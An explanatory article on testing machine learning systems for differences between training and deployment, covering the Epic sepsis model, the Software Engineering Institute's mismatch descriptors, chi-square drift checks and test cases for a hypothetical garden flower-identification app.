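# Testing machine learning systems for differences between training and deployment, and what testing cannot ensure

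## How deployment can differ from training

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. To build a program that names flowers, developers collect photographs, label each with the right name, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers in a large formula until its output matches the labels as often as possible. The finished formula is a trained model, which takes an input (a photograph) and returns an output (a name). No line of it describes a foxglove, so a reviewer cannot check it by reading it. Developers instead test whether the model works by running it on cases whose answers are already known.

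Developers usually get test cases by setting aside part of their data before training. A test on this data, called a held-out test, can reveal whether a model has memorized the answers in its training data and fails on other examples. It cannot replace testing under deployment conditions, which are the inputs, users, equipment, surroundings and connected software that a system meets in real use. For example, a model trained on photographers' pictures of flowers may be used by a visitor pointing a cheap device at a flower bed. Testers therefore have to find out how training and deployment differ, and whether the differences matter.

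### What a held-out test measures

Let X stand for the input and Y for its correct label, and let P be the probability distribution that gives how often each combination of the two turns up. A model h errs when h(X) differs from Y. Its expected error under P is the probability of that event, a sum over all inputs x and labels y:

error_P(h) = Σ P(x, y) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

The bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If some mistakes are worse than others, a loss for each kind of mistake replaces the 1, and the expected error becomes an average loss. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) lets the label vary at random for a given input, which allows for noisy labels and for causes that the input does not show. For example, a photograph that doesn't show a plant's leaves may fit two species equally well.

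Nobody knows P exactly, so testers estimate the error as the share of wrong answers on n held-out cases. If those cases are independent draws from P, the estimate is right on average and typically misses by about √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the true error on P. For a model that errs 10% of the time, the typical miss is about one percentage point with a thousand test photographs and about 0.3 with ten thousand. A larger held-out set makes the estimate of the error on P more precise, but it does not reduce the gap between that error and error_Q(h), the error on the deployment distribution Q.

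A model's error rate can be much higher in deployment than in a sound held-out test, even if the model has not changed. Suppose a flower model errs on 5% of sharp photographs and 40% of blurred ones. If 2% of the held-out photographs are blurred, its held-out error is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40%, or 5.7%. If 30% of visitors' photographs are blurred, its error in the garden is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 40%, or 15.5%.

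Such a rise cannot exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. In the example, if blur is the only difference, this limit is 28 percentage points and the actual rise is 9.8. The limit is of little practical use because computing it requires knowledge of Q, which the developers lack.

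Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, trace the problem in automated driving to the common practice of collecting one dataset and splitting it into training and test sets. The two sets then closely resemble each other, but their relation to the data in operation is unknown, or developers silently assume that it is close. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in their textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that models tend to generalize to new cases when there is enough data, the built-in assumptions are suitable, and the new cases come from the same distribution as the training set.

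Their book also explains why a held-out test can hide a weakness. If most cars in a dataset are photographed on highways, a model can score well by responding to the road. The held-out photographs contain the same highways, so the score stays high there but drops sharply on photographs of cars in fields.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution mismatch is a difference between the distribution of the training or test data and that of the data in deployment. It helps to ask which part of the distribution has moved. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

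P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. Such a shift does harm only if it makes inputs on which the model is weak more common. If visitors to a garden took better photographs than those in the dataset, the error might even fall.

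Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a screening model moves from a hospital where 7% of patients have a disease to one where 2% do, and sick patients look the same in both places. The model flags 60% of the sick and wrongly flags 12% of the healthy at both hospitals. Per thousand patients, the first hospital gets about 42 correct alarms and 112 false ones, and the second gets 12 correct and 118 false. The share of alarms that are correct drops from 27% to 9%. The expected error rate still falls, from about 14% to 12.6%, because there are fewer sick patients to miss, so a tester who tracked only the error rate would not notice that the alarms had become less reliable.

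Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. For example, when botanists move a species to another genus, existing photographs of it need a new label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what these models estimate. Concept drift is also hard to notice because the inputs look the same as before, so detecting it requires new labels.

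Researchers can produce these shifts on purpose. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates covariate shift by blurring images or changing their colours while keeping the labels, and concept drift by keeping the images and reassigning the labels. Outside the laboratory, the shifts usually occur together. The terms are also used loosely, and Kuwajima and colleagues list "concept drift" and "distributional shift" as names for the same phenomenon.

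### A flower app on a borrowed device

Some failures in deployment have causes other than a change in the data distribution. In *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024), Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute use a hypothetical example to distinguish the causes of failure. A botanical garden lends visitors small devices with an app that identifies flowers and gives information about them. The developers trained the app's model on a public dataset of flower categories. The devices are inexpensive, with a weak processor, 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space.

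Members of the public take slightly blurry photographs, and the loaned devices sometimes lose an image's red, green or blue colour channel. Both problems change the model's inputs, so both are distribution mismatches, although a hardware fault causes the second. They are covariate shift as long as the flower can still be identified from the picture. If blur removes the detail that distinguishes two species, P(Y | X) changes as well, because the correct answer becomes uncertain.

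A model that needs 900 MB of memory will fail on a 512 MB device even if the visitor's photograph is perfect and P and Q are identical. To test for blur and lost channels, Brower-Sinning and colleagues call for altered copies of the test photographs. To test the memory limit, they reuse the original held-out photographs, because the developers' wrong assumption was about the device, and measure how much memory the model uses on the loaned device. If the developers then shrink the model to fit, they have a different h and must measure its error again too.

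The Software Engineering Institute uses a wider term, ML mismatch, for problems that arise when one team makes a wrong assumption about part of a machine learning system. The term covers both the blurred photograph and the missing memory. In both cases, somebody at the garden probably knew a relevant fact that the people training the model did not. This is the reason to record such facts in structured records, called descriptors, and to state an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work.

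Cheap cameras have contributed to the same problem in medicine. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a model for detecting retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that found 87% of cases in validation. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) was between 60% and 80%, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag) fell as low as 14%. Poorer images from the cameras used in routine screening explain only part of the gap, because the patients differed as well.

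### The Epic sepsis model

One of the best-documented failures is a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly and is hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk at short intervals. Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

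In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the sepsis model, meaning a test on patients from outside the developer's own data. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold the team chose, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics, the group that early warnings are meant to help.

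In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic argued that the team had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it cannot reduce the number of missed cases. It also would not change the area under the curve of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

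In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 by differences in how the two sides defined sepsis and its onset, and says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal agencies and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. In the notation above, much of the gap therefore lay in Y, not in a difference between patients. Even a very large held-out test would have confirmed Epic's figures if it used Epic's labels.

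*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of the model's scores for 77,000 hospitalised adults, which shows how much the timing mattered. Over the whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time. With only the data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%, and before anyone had ordered a blood culture it was 53%. The researchers suspect that the records reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, through tests and treatments already under way. Like the highway behind the car, these cues work in retrospective data but are missing when a warning would be useful.

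Changes in the patients also mattered. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of nine hospitals that found worse performance where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The pandemic then changed the patients at many hospitals at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The team did not measure accuracy, and the rise does not establish that the model became less accurate, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The University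 of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

Epic replaced the model in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, before the Michigan validation appeared. The new version uses a different technique and an international consensus definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and each hospital can fit it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all done so. The new version performed better, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It kept most of that performance when the team counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the sepsis. But it still behaves differently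 from place to place. To catch 60% of cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

Two other evaluations from 2026 show how much the measured area under the curve depends on the tester's choices. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and the patients fixed at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and varied only the definition of sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version, without local fitting, at three hospitals near Boston. The area under the curve was 0.86 with one score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when predictions were judged hour by hour, which is closer to how clinicians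 receive alerts. The hourly evaluation also found about 24 false alerts for every true one. P therefore has to describe the right unit of evaluation, such as the stay or the hour, as well as the right population.

In August 2025, years after critics published their findings on the original model, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still running it and 95 were using the second version.

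## What a mismatch descriptor records

Each descriptor covers one part of a machine learning system, in a form that a program can compare with the descriptors of the other parts. Its attributes are the individual facts it records, such as the share of each species in the training photographs or the memory of the garden's devices. The Software Engineering Institute proposed descriptors in 2019 to find wrong assumptions before they cause failures.

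### The 2019 proposal

*Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt, 2019) starts from how organisations divide the work. Data scientists build the model, software engineers integrate it into a larger program, and operations staff run and monitor the result. The groups often work separately and use different vocabularies, and in the public sector they may belong to three separate organisations. Each group makes assumptions about what the others supply. The parts of the system also change at different rates, so a correct assumption can later become wrong.

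Wrong assumptions can cause several problems. A model may run slowly in operation because the developers tested it on different computers. Engineers may have to write a lot of connecting code because the model's inputs and outputs do not match the program's data types. They may also release an inadequately tested system if they cannot repeat the data scientists' tests. Operations staff may monitor quantities that do not reveal a decline in accuracy.

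Lewis and colleagues proposed recording the attributes of each part in a machine-readable file. People could use the files as checklists, and programs could compare them. To decide which attributes to include, the team planned to gather mismatches from practitioners, gather attributes from the literature and code repositories, and match the two lists. If no attribute could be used to detect a mismatch, a field was missing. For each attribute, the team would also ask who could supply the value, whether collecting it was realistic, and how to confirm it.

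### What practitioners had not been told

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) report the first phase of this work in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*. Between November 2019 and July 2020, they interviewed 20 practitioners who had developed or deployed machine learning systems for real use. In one-hour interviews, they asked for examples of mismatch, the consequences of each, and the information that would have prevented it.

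Two researchers independently judged each segment of the transcripts, and a third settled disagreements. A segment counted as a mismatch if someone had made a wrong assumption about part of the system and sharing information would have avoided the problem. The researchers excluded problems internal to one group, such as engineers using different versions of Python, and problems that sharing information could not solve, such as a shortage of training data.

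The interviews yielded 140 mismatches and 232 pieces of missing information, because one mismatch could involve several. The team sorted these into seven categories and 34 subcategories. The seven categories were based on which part of the system the missing information described.

| Category | Share of missing information | Subcategories | Most common gap, with its share of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
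| Trained model | 36% | 9 | Test cases and data (17%); specifications and interfaces (17%) |
| Operational environment | 16% | 3 | Runtime metrics, logs and user feedback (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | 5 | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | 5 | Metadata, such as when and how someone collected the data (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | 4 | Programming languages, tools and libraries (45%) |
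| Operational data | 8% | 5 | Statistics of the data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | 3 | Details of how raw data became training data (62%) |

About 21 of the 232 pieces of information, or 9%, are facts needed to compare data distributions, namely statistics of the operational data, statistics of the training data and metadata about the raw data. Interviewees more often lacked a specification, a test case or a clear purpose. One data scientist described a typical assignment as "Go do some data science to it". A software engineer who had to move models from R into other languages traced some strange failures to differences in how R and Python handle decimal numbers. These shares reflect what 20 people remembered and chose to mention, so they do not measure how often each mismatch occurs or how much harm it does.

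The team then asked practitioners to rate how important it was to share each kind of information. The 31 who replied were 16 data scientists, ten software engineers and five people in operations or other roles. Most ratings fell between "important" and "very important", with some differences between the groups. All 16 data scientists rated evaluation metrics that highly, but only eight of the ten engineers did. All ten engineers rated test cases and data that highly, as did 14 of the data scientists.

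Lewis and colleagues take the ratings to confirm that they identified real causes of mismatch. This confirmation is weak because 15 of the replies came from the interviewees, whom the team also relied on to pass the survey on to colleagues. The two parts of the study also disagree in places. Missing runtime metrics were involved in 20 mismatches, more than any other subcategory, but survey respondents rated them "not important" more often than any other attribute of the operational environment. The team attributes the difference to how few operations staff replied. Most interviewees could not name an operations person on their team, which may help explain why the information was missing.

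### Eight descriptors for the garden app

The Software Engineering Institute later turned the categories into files and released *TEC*, an open-source tool for filling in the files, sharing them and detecting mismatches. Its documentation lists eight descriptors. It uses "production" where the interview study used "operational", and it has a separate descriptor for the data pipeline, the code that prepares data for the model.

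The following table applies the eight descriptors to the garden app. The device's 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space come from the original example, and the other values are hypothetical.

| Descriptor | What it records | Entries for the garden app |
|---|---|---|
| System context | Business goals, task, success criteria, usage and risks | Name the flower in a visitor's photograph; at most 10% wrong answers |
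| Raw data | Unprocessed sources of the training data | Public collection of photographs, mostly from good cameras |
| Data pipeline | Code that prepares data for the model | Output of 224 × 224 pixels; colour order blue, green, red |
| Training data | Data for training the model | 50% roses, 30% tulips, 20% lilies; 2% blurred |
| Trained model | The model that the garden will deploy | Input of 224 × 224 pixels; colour order red, green, blue; needs 900 MB of memory |
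| Development environment | Computers and software for integration and testing | Workstation with 32 GB of memory |
| Production environment | Computers that run the model in use | Device with 512 MB of memory, of which other software takes 150 MB; 128 GB of disk space |
| Production data | Data that the model processes in use | Trial week of 1,000 photographs: 400 roses, 300 tulips, 300 lilies; 30% blurred |

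A careful reader could find several problems in this table without a program, but real systems have far more attributes, and different people fill in the rows at different times. The plan in the 2021 study was therefore to define the descriptors in JSON Schema, a standard for specifying which fields a data file must contain and what kind of value each may hold. A program can then find the device's memory in the same place, as a number, in every project.

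### From attributes to predicates

The Software Engineering Institute planned to express each mismatch as a predicate, which is a statement about attributes that is either true or false. This would let a program look up the values and check the predicate. The 2019 and 2021 papers illustrate this with numbered placeholder attributes and three kinds of predicate: an inequality, an equality and a statistical test.

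The garden's memory problem is an inequality. A mismatch exists if

memory for the model + memory for other software > memory of the device

The program reports a mismatch because 900 + 150 > 512. If the developers shrink the model to 400 MB, the program still reports a mismatch, because 400 + 150 is 550. An engineer who compared only the model's 400 MB with the 512 MB available would approve it.

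The colour order of the pipeline's output must be the same as that of the model's input. In the table, the pipeline delivers blue first, but the model takes red first. The app would not crash, because the numbers have the right format, but it would process a red rose as though it were blue and might return the wrong name. This kind of mismatch is easy to miss when using the app, but comparing two fields is enough to find it.

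The same kind of comparison might have exposed part of the problem with Epic's sepsis model, which Epic and the Michigan team tested against different definitions of sepsis. If both definitions had been recorded as attributes, an equality check would have failed before anyone relied on an alert. But hospitals could not have learned from a descriptor that the model's scores might reflect clinicians' suspicions unless somebody had already known this and the descriptor had a field for it.

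Predicates are only as reliable as the entries they compare. If a developer measured the model's memory use on one photograph but the app processes five at a time, the recorded figure is too low and the check may pass when it should fail. If a field is blank, the check can't run at all, so each record needs someone responsible for keeping it current.

### Comparing distributions with a chi-square test

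An equality check is too strict for comparing the mix of flowers in training with the mix in the garden, because a sample of visitors' photographs would almost never match the training shares exactly, even if the underlying shares were identical. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya therefore use a chi-square test, which checks whether the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. They sketch a tool that tests data from operation against the distribution recorded in the training data descriptor.

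For each class, let O be the observed number of deployment photographs and E the number expected if the training shares still applied. The test statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The training shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, so among 1,000 photographs the expected numbers are 500 roses, 300 tulips and 200 lilies. The garden's trial week produced 400, 300 and 300. The calculation is

(400 − 500)²/500 + (300 − 300)²/300 + (300 − 200)²/200 = 20 + 0 + 50 = 70

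With three classes, independent draws from the training distribution would give a value above 5.99 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 70 is strong evidence that the mix has changed. The rose and lily counts are both off by 100, but the lilies contribute more to the value because 100 is a larger fraction of the 200 lilies expected than of the 500 roses expected.

Suppose the app becomes popular and visitors take a million photographs, of which 50.2% show roses, 29.9% tulips and 19.9% lilies. The observed numbers differ from the expected ones by 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000. The statistic is 8 + 3.3 + 5, or 16.3, so the test raises an alarm again. It has correctly detected a difference, but one too small to matter. If only the mix has changed, the error rate can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is 0.2 percentage points here, compared with a limit of 10 in the trial week.

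The statistic grows in proportion to the number of photographs when the observed shares stay the same. A test with a fixed threshold of 5.99 therefore detects smaller changes as use of the app grows, and it can miss large changes when there is little data. With only 20 photographs, of eight roses, six tulips and six lilies, the shares would match those of the trial week, but the statistic would be 1.4 and the test would raise no alarm. A better predicate would also set a minimum size for the difference, such as three percentage points, and require enough photographs to detect it.

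Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, who built Google's tools for checking data, found in *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning* that chi-square tests produce many false alarms on large datasets. Repeated testing adds more, since a program that checks 100 unchanged attributes every day at the 5% level will raise about five false alarms a day. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that averaged 2.1 times the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of an earlier method in a case study at a large technology company.

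The test also requires the correct label for each deployment photograph. Nobody at the garden has labelled them, and if the test used the app's own answers, it could not distinguish a change in which flowers visitors photograph from a change in the model's mistakes. If blur makes the model mistake roses for lilies, the share of photographs it labels as lilies will rise even though visitors photograph the same flowers as before. The garden could pay a botanist to label a random sample, or test attributes that a program can measure directly, such as brightness.

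Even a large, real change in the data may not reduce a model's accuracy. The Software Engineering Institute's *Research Review 2021* (2021) describes a follow-on project, led by Lewis, to develop measures that predict when a model's accuracy will fall below a chosen threshold. Companies usually retrained models at regular intervals without monitoring this decline, so they could retrain too late or more often than necessary. The project planned to study models that detect objects in satellite images.

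### When every attribute matches

A program that compares attributes one at a time can miss a severe mismatch. Suppose a simpler flower model distinguishes only roses from tulips, and its descriptors record two attributes of the photographs, species and light. The number of photographs with each combination, out of every 1,000, is as follows:

| Combination | Training | Deployment | Model's error rate |
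|---|---|---|---|
| Rose in sun | 450 | 50 | 2% |
| Rose in shade | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Tulip in sun | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Tulip in shade | 450 | 50 | 2% |

In both columns, half of the photographs show roses and half were taken in the sun, so a chi-square test gives exactly zero for species and for light. But the combinations of species and light that were common in training are rare in the garden, and the rare ones are common. The model learned from the training photographs to treat sunlight as a sign of a rose, much as a car detector can learn to respond to the highway. Its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%, on data like the training set, and 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 40%, or 36.2%, in the garden.

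A chi-square test on the four combinations would detect the problem, because the statistic is about 7,111 and the threshold for four classes is 7.81. To run the test, the developers have to record the joint distribution of species and light, so they have to suspect in advance that the combination matters.

Recording every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten attributes with five values each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations, and a thousand photographs would leave almost all of them empty. Recording every pair of attributes is more practical, since 45 pairs with 25 combinations each require only 1,125 counts. These counts would catch the example above, but they would miss a change that appears only when three attributes are taken together.

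Practice in 2018 fell well short of even this. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shift, observed that machine learning pipelines rarely checked incoming data for changes in distribution. The data validation tools for TensorFlow, Google's widely used machine learning software, compared only summary statistics of the two datasets.

### Datasheets, model cards and data schemas

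Descriptors resemble several other kinds of documentation, which differ in what they cover and who can use them. Datasheets for datasets date from 2018 and are named after the sheets that accompany electronic components. Their questions cover when, where and how someone gathered the data, what uses the creators recommend and, if the data concern people, those people's demographics and consent. A datasheet could show that the garden's training photographs came mostly from good cameras, but not how the loaned devices behave, because its writer did not know about the garden.

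Model cards, which followed in 2019, describe a trained model. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) lists the standard card's nine sections, which include intended uses, training and evaluation data, and ethical considerations. A section on factors covers the groups, instruments and surroundings that affect performance, and another reports results separately for each. A good card for the flower model might therefore give the model's error on blurred photographs. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of documentation for voice data, distinguishes datasheets, which are about what goes into a model, from model cards, which are about its performance.

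The 2021 mismatch study gives three reasons why datasheets, model cards and similar records for AI services were not enough. They left out the perspectives of software engineers and operations staff, programs could not read them, and they helped people choose or evaluate an existing dataset or model but not develop a whole system. For testing, the most important difference is that the Software Engineering Institute's descriptors cover both sides of an assumption. For example, a card may give a model's memory requirement, but a tester can check that requirement only when another record gives the device's memory.

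Google's data schemas are closer to descriptors, because both people and programs can read them. For each field in a dataset, a schema can specify whether the field holds a number or text, which values are permitted, and the smallest share of examples in which the field must appear. It can also limit how much the distribution differs between training and use, or between one batch of data and the next.

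One Google team used such checks on a system for collecting customer feedback in apps. A text field had mixed capitals in the training data but was lower case in deployment, so the model treated identical words as different. The team converted the training values to lower case, and the model's performance improved measurably. A person reading a datasheet would probably not have noticed this difference.

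Schemas have a much longer record of practical use than the Software Engineering Institute's descriptors. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of Google's product teams used the system it describes to check several petabytes of data a day. It credits the system with catching errors early, improving models and saving engineers' time. But a data schema covers only data. It could detect that the garden's photographs had lost a colour channel, but not that the model needed more memory than the device has, or that the garden and the developers defined success differently.

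### Whether descriptors reduce failures

The interview study is good evidence that people building machine learning systems lack information that their colleagues have, but it cannot show how many failures descriptors would prevent. The researchers counted an example only if sharing information would have solved it, so all 140 mismatches were preventable by definition. Problems such as too little training data, which may be just as common or as harmful, were not counted. The judgment that information would have helped was also made in hindsight, when everybody knew which fact had mattered.

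The 20 interviewees all had existing working relationships with the Software Engineering Institute, and most were data scientists. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that this small group may not represent practitioners in general and that a larger study might find other mismatches. They suspect, for example, that trouble moving models between programming languages came up so often because many of the interviewees who reported it worked in government, where outside contractors build the models.

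Bhat and colleagues cite a study with a similar finding. Interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning systems into use. Lewis co-wrote the study with three others, so it is not fully independent, but its sample was more than twice as large.

The original proposal set two evaluation targets: practitioners should agree with 90% of the team's analysis, and scripts should automatically detect two or three mismatches in one project. Meeting both would have shown that descriptors were plausible and that programs could use them, but not that teams with descriptors had fewer failures than teams without them.

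No controlled comparison of that kind appears to have followed. The closest evidence concerns datasheets. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked machine learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data for face recognition. Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one. This supports the assumption that a written record can draw attention to a problem. But the experiment concerned ethical problems in data and did not measure whether the resulting systems failed less often.

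Any benefit also depends on people filling in the records, and experience with voluntary documentation is discouraging. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In July 2022 only 21,902 of its 55,280 models, about 40%, had a model card with anything in it. For datasets the figure was 1,925 of 6,758, or 28%. Bhat and colleagues examined cards for some of the site's most downloaded models and found that most developers still left out information users needed, such as how the data had been collected.

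Better tools may help. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, which prompts data scientists to write and update a model card while they develop the model. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those who used it adopted better documentation practices and thought more carefully about ethical questions. A required field in a descriptor could have a similar effect, although people can fill it in carelessly. *Right the docs* adds that documentation alone cannot correct bias. Somebody has to read it and respond, for example by collecting more varied data.

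The Software Engineering Institute has since made TEC part of a broader process called Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE). As *MLTEing Models* (2023) describes it, the people building a system and those who will depend on it negotiate requirements, evaluate the model against them and report the results. According to the institute's *New SEI Tool Enhances Machine Learning Model Test and Evaluation*, MLTE combines TEC's detection of mismatched expectations with test cases that developers derive from scenarios of use.

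Lewis (2024), in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, reported "very positive feedback and results" from the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, which helped develop MLTE, but gave no failure rates. As a next step, she proposed measuring the practice within the Department of Defense by the time between the end of the government's developmental tests and when a system passes all its operational tests. A shorter interval would suggest that teams were finding mismatches earlier. A more direct experiment would be to plant known mismatches in a project and compare the number found by teams with descriptors to the number found by other teams without them.

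## Turning descriptors into test cases

The garden's descriptors show that 30% of visitors' photographs are blurred, compared with 2% of the training photographs, but not how many more flowers the app will misidentify as a result. To find out, developers need a test case, which specifies a set of inputs, the context in which the model runs on them, and a condition for passing.

Such test cases are often missing. In their 2021 interview study, Lewis and colleagues recorded 14 mismatches over test cases and data. One software engineer had never been able to get "some reasonable test we could run" from the data scientists. Others had received test data and results but could not build adequate tests from the development data. That data did not account for the uncertainty in a model's outputs, and it contained no faulty inputs or inputs unlike the training data.

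Lewis later described the problem for both model developers and the engineers who integrate their models. Developers have no requirements to test against and don't know what system their model will be part of. The engineers don't know how to test the model and have no specification from which to derive tests.

### The six parts of a scenario

Brower-Sinning and colleagues derive test cases from quality attribute scenarios, a format that software architects use to turn a vague wish, such as "the app should cope with blur", into something measurable. A quality attribute is a testable property of a system, such as its robustness, speed or memory use. In MLTE, the Software Engineering Institute's testing tool, a team records each scenario on a form called a negotiation card. The form has six fields for a scenario, and each supplies part of a test case:

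| Field | Entry for the blur scenario | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| System quality | Robustness to blur | Measurement: the property to measure |
| Stimulus | A blurry picture taken at the garden | Data: blurred photographs |
| Source of stimulus | The flower identification app | Data: the format and route by which photographs arrive |
| Environment | Normal operations | Context: where and under what load to run the model |
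| Response | The model names the flower | Measurement: the share of correct names |
| Response measure | Same rate of correct names as for sharp pictures | Pass condition |

The same card records many of the facts found in descriptors, including the share of each label, the format of the inputs and the memory available in production, so a team can write the scenario next to the facts that prompted it. But for the blur scenario, the developers still have to decide how strong the blur should be, how many photographs to use and what counts as "the same rate".

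### Four tests for the garden app

One scenario on MLTE's sample card requires the app to identify at least 90% of flowers correctly regardless of location. To test this, developers need photographs from every garden, grouped by garden into slices (parts of the data that share an attribute). Suppose three gardens supply 600, 300 and 100 photographs, and the model identifies 95%, 93% and 78% of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 92.7%, but it fails at the third garden. The 90% requirement therefore has to apply to each slice separately.

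MLTE is a package for the programming language Python, in which the test for one garden might look like this:

```python
TestCase(
    identifier="accuracy_third_garden",
    goal="Name flowers correctly at every location",
    qas_list=["qas1"],
    validator=Real.greater_or_equal_to(0.90),
    measurement=ExternalMeasurement(
        output_evidence_type=Real, function=share_correct
    ),
)
```

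The `qas_list` entry links the test to its scenario. The measurement calls a developer-written function that runs the model on the third garden's photographs and returns the share of correct names. The validator compares that share with 0.90.

A small slice makes this threshold unreliable. A model that is right 92% of the time has about a 21% chance of failing the test by getting fewer than 45 out of 50 photographs right. If three gardens each supply 50 photographs, the model has about a 50% chance of failing at one or more of them.

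For the blur test, developers can apply several strengths of blur to copies of the held-out photographs. The original labels are still valid as long as the flower remains recognisable. Software blur may differ from the blur produced by a cheap lens and an unsteady hand, so it is worth photographing some of the same flowers with a loaned device to check that the model's error rate is similar on both sets of images.

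Testing for a lost colour channel requires three altered copies of each photograph, one without red, one without green and one without blue. Developers first need to know what the faulty device delivers. If it fills the missing channel with zeros, the model will run and may return a wrong name. If it delivers a file with two channels, the app may crash. Some species may be impossible to tell apart without a certain colour, and for these the app should report that it cannot identify the flower.

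The memory test has to run on a loaned device. The card requires that no errors occur because of unavailable resources. A numerical limit is stricter, because it also rules out a model that uses too much memory but happens not to crash during the test. Other software takes 150 of the device's 512 MB, so the model passes if its peak use stays below 362 MB.

### Choosing a test for each kind of mismatch

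The four tests cover only some of the ways a descriptor can reveal a problem. The table below lists six kinds of mismatch and the kinds of test for them, with examples from the garden.

| Mismatch | Kind of test | Example | Possible pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition is rarer in training than in use | Slice | Photographs from one garden | At least 90% correct in the slice |
| A known fault alters the inputs | Transformed inputs | Blurred copies; copies without red | Accuracy falls by less than a stated margin |
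| Deployment data differ in unknown ways | Replayed deployment data | Visitors' photographs from the trial week, labelled by a botanist | At least 90% correct |
| Some inputs are faulty or outside the task | Malformed or unfamiliar inputs | A damaged file; a picture of a dog | An error message or "unknown", with no crash |
| Two parts use different formats or conventions | Integration | A known photograph passed through the whole app | Result close to the one the developers recorded |
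| The equipment is weaker than assumed | Resource | Held-out photographs run on a loaned device | Peak memory below 362 MB |

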